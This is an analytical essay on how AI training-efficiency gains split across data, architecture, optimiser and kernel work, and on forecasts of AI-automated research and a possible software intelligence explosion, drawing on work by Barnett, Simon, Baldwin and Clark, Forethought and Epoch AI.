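A kernel that computes the same result as the old one is the easiest improvement to develop separately. An engineer can compare the two versions' outputs on a few batches of any text while the data team keeps using the old kernel. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and classed 13 as more efficient ways of doing mathematically equivalent operations. These 13 include FlashAttention and most methods of splitting work between chips. The data team still needs to know how much faster training has become, because a faster run can process more tokens for the same money. If good text is scarce, the team may have reason to filter less strictly to supply the extra tokens.

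A new attention design depends much more on kernels. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), gives utilisation of about 43 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 41 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter one. AI2 achieved this partly with custom kernels for attention and for the layer that predicts the next token. Researchers who redesign attention may not be able to use the existing kernel. They can test the new design's effect on loss with slow code, but if that code reaches only 10 per cent utilisation instead of 40, every experiment takes four times as long. They can't measure how much money the design saves until someone writes a fast version.

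A new optimiser needs a new search for the step size and weight decay, and the best values may differ between architectures. Suppose a developer has three optimisers and three architectures, with one old and two new of each. Trying eight step sizes for every combination takes 72 runs. Testing the new optimisers only on the old architecture, and the new architectures only with the old optimiser, takes 40 runs, including the baseline. But those runs don't provide the best step size for a new optimiser on a new architecture. Separate teams can work on optimisers and architectures at first, but somebody has to retune the combination.

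Data work also depends on the step-size schedule, because developers often save their best text for the end of training, when the step size is shrinking. AI2 defines Olmo 3's training stages by both the data and the schedule. An earlier model, OLMo 2 1B, trained on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion while the step size fell steadily to zero. Once the first stage finishes, data teams can start many versions of the second stage from the same saved model. Each version uses 1.25 per cent as many tokens as the first stage, so 80 versions would take about as much compute as the first stage.

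*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used OLMo 2 1B in this way. It started from AI2's saved model, including the optimiser's running averages, and followed the official recipe and data order. It replaced only selected text, so AI2's own run served as the control. The experiment shows that a separate team can test late-stage data with little compute when the developer has fixed and published everything else.

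Number formats affect several parts at once. An engineer can write an 8-bit matrix multiplication independently, but coarser rounding changes the training run, so checking a few batches isn't enough. Barnett estimates that the experiments for FP8-LM, a method of training with 8-bit numbers, took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 170 times as much as those for FlashAttention. A later change to the network or the optimiser can produce larger numbers than the format handles well, so the developer has to check again that training is stable.

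Teams can also affect each other's results without noticing, through the software settings for a run. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists what its experiment records should contain for others to replicate a run, including random seeds, the way chips divide the work, the number format at each stage of the calculation, chip clock speeds and software versions. If a kernel team changes a default rounding setting halfway through another team's ablation, the result may reflect the change in rounding instead of the idea being tested.

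### Near-decomposability and modular design

These partial dependencies are common in complex systems. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the whole building takes days to reach one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures.

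Teams working on data and exact kernels can ignore each other from week to week. Over months, the kernels affect the data team mainly by changing how many tokens the budget can pay for. Optimisers and architectures are harder to work on separately, because the details of one can change the best settings for the other.

Simon also shows how much easier search becomes when people can judge each part separately. He imagines a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. There are 100¹⁰ combinations, so a thief would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one by one in about 500 tries. A reliable ablation is like the click, because it shows that one choice is right before the others are settled. When two choices interact, changing one changes which option is best for the other, as if turning one dial moved the place where another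 clicks.

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who studied the computer industry, developed this idea into a theory of modular design. In *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (2006), they give three purposes for dividing a design into modules: to make complexity manageable, to allow parallel work and to accommodate future uncertainty. The division depends on what Baldwin calls design rules, which an interview page from The Innovation Show describes as explicit constraints that let people who had no part in the original design build compatible pieces. In language-model training, a shared baseline and evaluation can serve this purpose, as in Li and colleagues' DCLM testbed.

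Modularity also lets a developer choose the best version of each part separately. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, Baldwin and Clark write Q(k) for the expected best result of k parallel attempts. If results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, Q(10) is about 1.54. Suppose a system has four such parts whose gains add, and ten teams each design a complete system. Each system's total has a standard deviation of 2, so the best is expected to be about 3.1 above average. If the developer instead picks the best of ten versions of each part, the expected gain is 4 × 1.54, or about 6.2. Compute multipliers add on a logarithmic scale, so this calculation applies to them if the parts don't interact.

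*The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) models the value of a modular system as roughly the sum of its modules' net values minus the cost of creating the architecture that separates them. A module's value depends on the cost of experiments and on its visibility, meaning how much of the rest of the system has to accommodate it. An exact attention kernel has much lower visibility than a new number format, so the same number of attempts will probably achieve more with the kernel.

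### A formula for connected parts

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, calculated how connections slow improvement. Their model has n parts, and the total cost is the sum of the parts' costs. At each attempt, an inventor picks a part at random and draws new costs for it and for the d − 1 other parts that depend on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the new costs add up to less than the old ones. The average total cost after t attempts is approximately

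c(t) = c(0) × (t/t₀ + 1)^(−1/(γd))

Here t₀ is a constant that depends on the design, and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. (This γ is unrelated to the scaling exponent.) When t is much larger than t₀, cost falls as t^(−1/(γd)).

Suppose γ = 1 and inventors have already made 1,000 attempts. Halving the cost takes 2ᵈ times as many attempts in total. If the parts are independent, d is 1 and the total is 2,000. If each change affects three parts, d is 3 and the total is 8,000. Ten times as many attempts would cut the cost tenfold in the first case but only 2.2-fold in the second. Adding research teams therefore helps much less when parts are closely connected.

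This is because several random changes made together rarely turn out well. If new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a part that now costs 0.1 has a 10 per cent chance of improving at each attempt. Three connected parts that cost 0.1 each improve only if their new costs add up to less than 0.3, which has a 0.45 per cent chance.

When some parts have more connections than others, the part that is hardest to improve eventually determines how fast the whole design improves. McNerney and colleagues simulated a design in which improving the hardest part always meant changing at least four parts together, while the next hardest needed only two. The hardest part came to account for most of the cost. The total cost then changed little for long periods, with occasional large drops. Designs with the same number of connections everywhere improved more steadily.

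The model suggests that reducing connections can speed up research, but its numbers don't apply directly to language models. Costs in the model add, like the times of separate operations within a training step, while improvements in data and architecture roughly multiply. Inventors in the model search at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, as McNerney and colleagues acknowledge. They propose a way to test the formula on real technologies but don't carry it out. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology. For instance, a researcher who understands why Muon's parameters kept growing can try weight decay without trying thousands of random changes first.

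### Compute for experiments

All teams draw on the same stock of chips. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of Hugging Face's playbook, reports that ablations and debugging for SmolLM3 took over 160,000 GPU-hours, more than half as many as the final run. If a GPU-hour does as much work in a test as in the main run, that is enough for at least 360 of the tests described above, though debugging used some of it. Doubling the number of teams without adding chips would halve each team's share.

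According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI labs spend more of their compute budgets on experiments than on final runs. This is true of the largest companies and also of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which have far less compute than the American leaders. Developers that copy published ideas therefore still need to test them.

Barnett's catalogue gives the best public evidence of how much compute individual innovations need. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible amount. The other 27 range from about 2 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10²³ FLOP, with a median of about 2.8 × 10²¹. Eight H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform the median amount of compute in about ten days.

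| Innovation | FLOP in experiments | Peak speed of the chips (trillion FLOP per second) | Mathematically equivalent to older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTD-P, a way of combining three kinds of parallelism | negligible | 479,232 | yes |
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 | no |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | yes |
| Grouped-query attention | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2,200 | no |
| FP8-LM | 1.1 × 10²³ | 15,824 | no |
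| Multi-token prediction (Meta) | 3.9 × 10²³ | not available | no |

A project that needs few FLOP may still need many chips. PTD-P's experiments used hardware equivalent to about 1,500 A100s, because engineers can't measure communication across a large cluster on a small one. The tests are short, but while they run, other teams can't use those chips.

Barnett estimates that limiting researchers to eight H100s, or to the compute used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in his catalogue. Many good ideas are therefore within reach of small teams working in parallel. But his totals leave out failed experiments, early exploration and most later tests at larger scale, so they understate the compute a company needs to find an idea and trust it in a main training run. He also found that, among innovations that needed a non-negligible amount of compute, the amount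 used grew by 2.5x a year. His catalogue excludes unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Noise and duplicated effort

Variation between repeat runs limits how small a gain a team can detect. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.0036 across repeat runs, the figure from Sengupta's experiments, and the reducible loss is 1.00. With Gundlach and colleagues' scaling exponent, a 1.05x gain lowers the loss by about 0.0045. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.0051, so comparing one run of each version could not reliably show the gain. The team would need about 12 runs of each version for the gain to be three times the standard error of the measured difference.

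A shared baseline can also give every team the same error. If the baseline run ends 0.0036 too high, each team will overestimate its gain by a factor of about 1.04. If the company then multiplies ten teams' gains together, the product will be nearly 1.5 times the true value. Running the baseline several times reduces this error for every team. AI2 released OLMo 2 1B's second-stage runs with three random seeds, so outside researchers can roughly estimate the variation for that stage.

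Teams may also duplicate each other's work. Increasing the number of teams on one part from ten to 20 raises the expected best result from 1.54 to 1.87 standard deviations, according to Baldwin and Clark's Q(k). Putting the extra ten teams on a second, independent part instead would add another 1.54. Some duplication is still useful when a part is very important or nobody knows which approach will work.

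Duplication between companies is harder to avoid because they keep their best methods secret. Epoch AI points out that several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Each group spent time and compute on a problem another had already solved, although knowing that a solution existed probably helped.

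### The single main run

However many teams a developer has, their work usually has to wait for the next main run. Suppose small tests take 8 weeks, the joint test 4 and the main run 12, or 24 weeks in total. If twice as many teams and chips halve the time for small tests, the cycle takes 20 weeks, a speed-up of 1.2x. Even if small tests took no time, the cycle would take 16 weeks. The developer can start testing ideas for the next model while the current one trains, so finished models can appear more often than every 24 weeks. But each idea still takes 24 weeks to go from first test to finished model.

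Mistakes in the main run are also expensive. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3's training run after 1 trillion tokens, 9 per cent of the planned total. Epoch AI suggests that companies with the largest runs may prefer proven recipes because a failed experiment at that size costs much more. A change with an expected gain of 1.05x isn't worth including if it also has a 10 per cent chance of forcing the developer to restart from scratch near the end of the run.

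Some changes can be made after the main pretraining run. *SmolLM3* describes how Hugging Face then trained the model of that name on another 100 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the number used in the main run, to lengthen the passages it could handle. The developers raised the limit from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to 64,000, adjusting the rotary encoding and adding more mathematics, code and reasoning text at each stage. Teams working on late-stage data or post-training can therefore continue while the main run is under way, but a change to the basic architecture usually has to wait for the next model.

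## What the division implies for forecasts

Suppose better data makes training 1.5x more efficient each year, better architectures and optimisers 1.25x, and better kernels 1.1x. (Patel and Han measured rates of about 1.5x for corpora and 1.25x for recipes.) If the gains multiply, total efficiency grows by 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.1, or 2.06x, a year. If data stops improving, growth falls to 1.38x. If data research instead runs three times as fast, and each year's worth of research at the old pace still gives 1.5x, data contributes 1.5³, or 3.38x, and the total reaches 4.64x a year.

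### Ceilings and overlaps

When a factor has a ceiling, as kernels do, faster research brings its gains sooner but doesn't make them larger. A training run at 40 per cent utilisation can gain about 2x in practice from better kernels, which takes a little over seven years at 1.1x a year. If AI systems made kernel research ten times as fast, developers would reach the same ceiling in about nine months and then gain nothing more from kernels.

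Gains from data and recipes may also overlap, so the last row of the table uses a joint rate of 1.6x, close to the one Patel and Han measured. Multiplying the two separate rates would give 1.88x.

| Assumptions | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| All three factors keep growing | 2.06x | 1,390x |
| Data stops improving | 1.38x | 24x |
| Kernel gains stop at 2x | 2.06x | 1,070x |
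| Kernel gains stop at 2x, and data and recipes overlap | 1.76x | 220x |

The overlap lowers the one-year forecast by 15 per cent and, if it recurs every year, the ten-year forecast by about 80 per cent. If data and recipes overlapped only once, because both had fixed the same problem, the forecast would fall by a fixed factor and growth would then continue at the old rate.

### Smooth and lumpy progress

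Forecasters also need to know how much the yearly gain is likely to vary. On a logarithmic scale, the gains from separate projects add up. If n unrelated projects each add μ doublings on average, with a standard deviation of σ, the total has an average of nμ and a standard deviation of σ√n. The variation relative to the average therefore shrinks as 1/√n.

Suppose 100 projects a year each have a 10 per cent chance of producing a 1.07x gain, which is a tenth of a doubling. The average gain is one doubling a year, and in about three years out of four the gain falls between 1.6x and 2.5x. Now suppose that all progress comes from 10x breakthroughs, with a 30 per cent chance of one each year. The average is still one doubling a year, but there is no progress in seven years out of ten.

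Real gains lie between these cases. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the average record sped up training by a factor of less than 1.05, but the sizes varied a lot. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists reductions in training time of 32 per cent from a bundle of known techniques, 30 per cent from FlexAttention and 21 per cent from Muon. Those three of the 76 records account for about 28 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

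Forethought points out in its notes on scale-dependent algorithms that a single invention can produce steady gains if it becomes more valuable with scale. A smooth record of progress therefore doesn't prove that many inventions produced it.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a similar question in a series of blog posts in 2008. Hanson argued from the history of innovation that AI progress would be gradual and widely shared. Most economic growth comes from many small improvements by many people, and he saw little reason to expect AI to be different. He thought a capable system would need a large stock of separate parts and knowledge, so no single team would find most of it.

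Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into how minds work to matter much more. He pointed to evolution, since human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same design, but only humans build advanced technology. On this view, a team with the right insights could pull far ahead, especially if its system could then improve its own design. But Forethought describes the human brain as largely a scaled-up primate brain, which would make it an example of what scaling up an old design can achieve.

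Steven Byrnes describes a related dispute in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. One school, which he loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, holds that people working on a machine-learning problem quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. In 2018, Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could nearly match the state of the art within three years. The other school expects a great many improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together cut the compute needed by orders of magnitude.

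Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the first school. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, better learning algorithms have probably given less than a 10x improvement since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. By that estimate, small innovations have contributed less than Hanson's view suggests. Byrnes still expects sudden progress if a new kind of AI replaces language models, but he doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence.

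A reader who drafted a reply with Claude objected that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two public model families from 2023 on HellaSwag with about a tenth of the compute. Gopher's paper describes no algorithm that obviously explains the gap. Byrnes replied that the cause might be Gopher's training data, which had about 20 times as much text from books. If he is right, the example is little evidence about algorithms, but it shows how much a forecast can miss by counting only famous inventions.

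### What AI systems have automated so far

Whether AI systems speed up progress depends on which parts of the work they can do. Their clearest successes are in code that a computer can test. In one task from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude tries to speed up a program that trains a small model. Successive versions of Claude raised the speed-up from about 3x to about 52x.

A gain that large depends on a slow starting point. If the original and final programs did the same arithmetic on the same hardware, the original ran at less than 2 per cent of the speed the hardware allowed. Commercial training runs already reach around 40 per cent of peak speed, so the same skill would speed them up far less.

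Gains on well-optimised code are much smaller. Cunningham and Shetty report that the AI system TTT-Discover made a kernel used in AlphaFold over 15 per cent faster than the best human versions. AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide compute by improving job scheduling. In the NanoGPT speedrun, one AI contribution replaced slow Python loops and saved about 1.2 per cent, and another combined two GPU operations and saved about 0.9 per cent.

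In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy tried automating work on a whole small training program. In his project, autoresearch, an agent edits the program, trains a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 for about five minutes on one H100, and checks whether the loss has fallen. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked together. Those changes cut the time nanochat takes to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent, an average of just over 0.5 per cent each.

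Karpathy said that the changes "stack up and actually improved nanochat". The 11 per cent gain came from all the changes together, so they didn't cancel out, but we can't tell whether their gains multiplied without knowing each one separately. The changes also seem to have transferred from the agent's five-minute tests to nanochat's full run, which at its January speed used nearly 300 times as much chip time as one test. But Chinchilla took more than 10,000 times as much compute as nanochat, so this is weak evidence about commercial models.

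Some of the successful changes were new random seeds, and there is no reason to expect gains from a lucky seed to transfer. If none of the 700 changes had any real effect, about 16 would still beat the baseline by two standard deviations by chance. The improvement in nanochat's full run is therefore better evidence than the number of changes the agent accepted.

Automation has had a more limited effect on data work. Language models already grade web pages, but someone still has to train a model to find out whether the new corpus is better. Wang and colleagues' shortened test takes about 110 GPU-hours. An agent that wrote filters instantly would still have to wait for those tests or use more chips.

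*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures. The paper also suggests that filtering pretraining data gives a one-off gain, while AI systems might keep producing new tasks for reinforcement learning. The evidence on research judgement is mixed. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the company's human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. Models also beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve optimisation problems, but often failed at complex debugging.

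### Why agents may run out of easy gains

Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to a robot that can pick only the lower apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, but more slowly. The share left on the tree is

remaining = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach. The amounts spent on people and agents are x_H and x_A, and r_H and r_A measure how quickly each finds apples for a given amount of money.

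Suppose the agent can reach 40 per cent of the remaining improvements, with r_H = 1 and r_A = 10. The developer should start by spending 0.18 units on the agent, which finds a third of all the improvements. The same money spent on people would find only 16 per cent. After that, people are the better use of money, and they find the same proportion of the remaining improvements per dollar as before, so the agent provides a one-off gain without permanently raising the rate of progress.

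A more capable agent could find improvements that earlier agents couldn't, causing another jump in progress. Progress might still look smooth, because companies release new models often and human discoveries create new work for agents. Within one article, Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of what agents could find in March 2026 range from about a week of professional work to about a month. On either estimate, running the agent twice would not find twice as much. Their model leaves out the cost of experiments and assumes that nobody steers the search towards promising areas.

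METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) proposes measuring when such a limit sets in by finding the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents' gains on the NanoGPT speedrun levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. METR roughly estimates that each 1 per cent improvement costs 2,500 dollars when people do the work, so they would gain only 1 or 2 per cent for the same money. The test covers agents working alone, while researchers usually use AI as a tool. METR acknowledges this limitation, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026).

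### Products and weak links

If improvements multiply, progress on one part helps at once. In a weak-link model, the slowest part limits the whole. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose compute costs add:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes and A is their overall efficiency. If both start equal and only one improves, the overall gain can never exceed 2x. This is Amdahl's law again. In the extreme case, overall efficiency equals that of the less efficient process, and improving the other does nothing.

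| Improvement in one of two equal parts | Overall gain if parts multiply | Overall gain if costs add | Overall gain if the weakest part sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2x | 1.33x | 1x |
| 10x | 10x | 1.82x | 1x |
| 100x | 100x | 1.98x | 1x |

AI help with one part can therefore cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Progress speeds up while that part still accounts for much of the cost, then slows once the other part makes up most of it.

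Both models can apply at the same time. Gains from data, recipes and kernels roughly multiply to reduce the cost of training a model, but the research behind each gain is a chain of necessary steps. Suppose a data project needs four weeks of programming and six weeks of experiments. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks instead of ten, a speed-up of 1.56x. For the forecast of 4.64x a year to hold, the whole project must run three times as fast, so the experiments have to speed up as well.

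### Returns to software research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. In its model, better software gives the developer more or better AI researchers, which speeds up research. But the easiest improvements come first, so each further gain takes more work.

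The balance depends on the returns to research, r. As Epoch AI explains, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose hardware is fixed and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the rate at which AI systems do research. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months, the next two take 12 and 24 months, and progress keeps slowing. If r is 2 and the first doubling again takes six months, each later one takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. In reality, progress would reach some limit first, but many doublings might happen before then.

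To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Forethought starts from doubling times of 8 months for training efficiency and about 4 months for the cost of running models, and settles on roughly 6 months for both. It concludes that software efficiency is probably growing faster than research effort, which would put r above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. The paper's forum version contrasts its forecast of several orders of magnitude of progress with the view of Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

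Limited compute for experiments is a major obstacle to a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections, since a fixed stock of chips limits how many ideas even a vast number of AI researchers can test. Training each new model also takes time. Forethought replies that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient. However, as Josephson argues, the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

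Anson Ho, in the Epoch AI newsletter post, makes two corrections that have opposite effects. One is that he thinks software progress is closer to 10x a year than the 3x behind the earlier estimates of r, which he says should raise those estimates several-fold. Measured logarithmically, 10x a year is about 2.1 times as fast as 3x, so r would roughly double if research effort grew at the same rate as before.

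His other correction lowers r. In existing models, software progress results from research effort, sometimes together with compute for experiments. But if two scale-dependent changes account for 91 per cent of the efficiency gain, as *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports, much of the measured progress came from larger training runs instead. Ho now considers an explosion less likely than he did, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which he wrote with Parker Whitfill, argues that estimates of r rest on weak data and misspecified models.

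### Whether the present feedback loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI already speeds up research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × research productivity gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms

Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1. The analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return to research is 1. It puts the last factor at 6.5, based on the relationship between ECI and training compute. For progress to accelerate by itself, one extra ECI point therefore has to raise research productivity by more than about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent.

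Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop has been too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

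Even a loop this weak could speed up progress considerably. If the three quantities stayed constant, a strength of 0.56 would make algorithmic efficiency grow about 2.3 times as fast in the long run as it would without AI help, since 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3. But that growth would fade once the number of researchers and chips stopped rising.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. If research effort triples each year, the required productivity gain changes as follows.

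| Yearly gain from better methods | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.43 | 36% |
| 3x, as Cunningham and colleagues assume | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10x, Anson Ho's best guess | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10x a year, the estimated 9 per cent would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would reduce the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

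The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, it would be about 17 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, describes the calibration as very loose and says they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

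### If compute growth slows

If software gains don't depend on scale, slower growth in compute doesn't change them. With training compute growing 4.2x a year and software efficiency 2.06x, effective compute grows 8.7x a year. If training compute stops growing, effective compute still grows 2.06x a year. In Forethought's model, software progress could even accelerate on fixed hardware if r is above 1 and AI systems do all the research.

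If the gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute also slows software progress. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with the actual growth in compute, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought spreads the gains over 2017 to 2025. The paper's own yearly rates cover a longer period and imply doubling times of about 10 and 18 months, a similar slowdown. Most of the progress at fixed compute comes from the switch to the Transformer, and without it the doubling time would be much longer.

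A slowdown from 7 to 13 months would reduce an estimated return to research of 1 to about 0.54. At 0.54, a software explosion at fixed compute would fade. Ho's main exception is data, since developers might keep improving models by building better reinforcement-learning tasks without larger training runs. But better data and reinforcement learning may also depend on scale.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme formula for scale dependence:

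capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. A leap in algorithms would have no further effect until training runs became larger.

They also suggest that history may mislead here. Companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to grow. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as some academic labs already do. AI systems doing research on fixed hardware would have the same incentive.

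According to Forethought's notes, scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely. Larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, and past experience can't predict how many. If training runs grew to 10³² FLOP before AI systems took over research, those systems might find many methods that are useless at 10²⁷ FLOP. If compute growth then paused, they would have far more left to discover than if it paused today.

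The other accounts imply different risks from a slowdown. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, the jumps in progress that come with more capable agents would probably be further apart. Byrnes expects a future kind of AI to need very little compute, in which case slower growth in compute would do little to delay it.

These differences matter for policies such as a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, after five years a run at the cap would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP using today's methods. At Forethought's 13-month doubling time, it would match a run of only about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that slower rate, the cap would stay effective for longer than the usual estimate implies, and there would be less need to restrict research as well.

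The opposite policy, slowing algorithmic research while training runs continue to grow, would be less effective. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built Transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times, and researchers would almost certainly notice the improvement.
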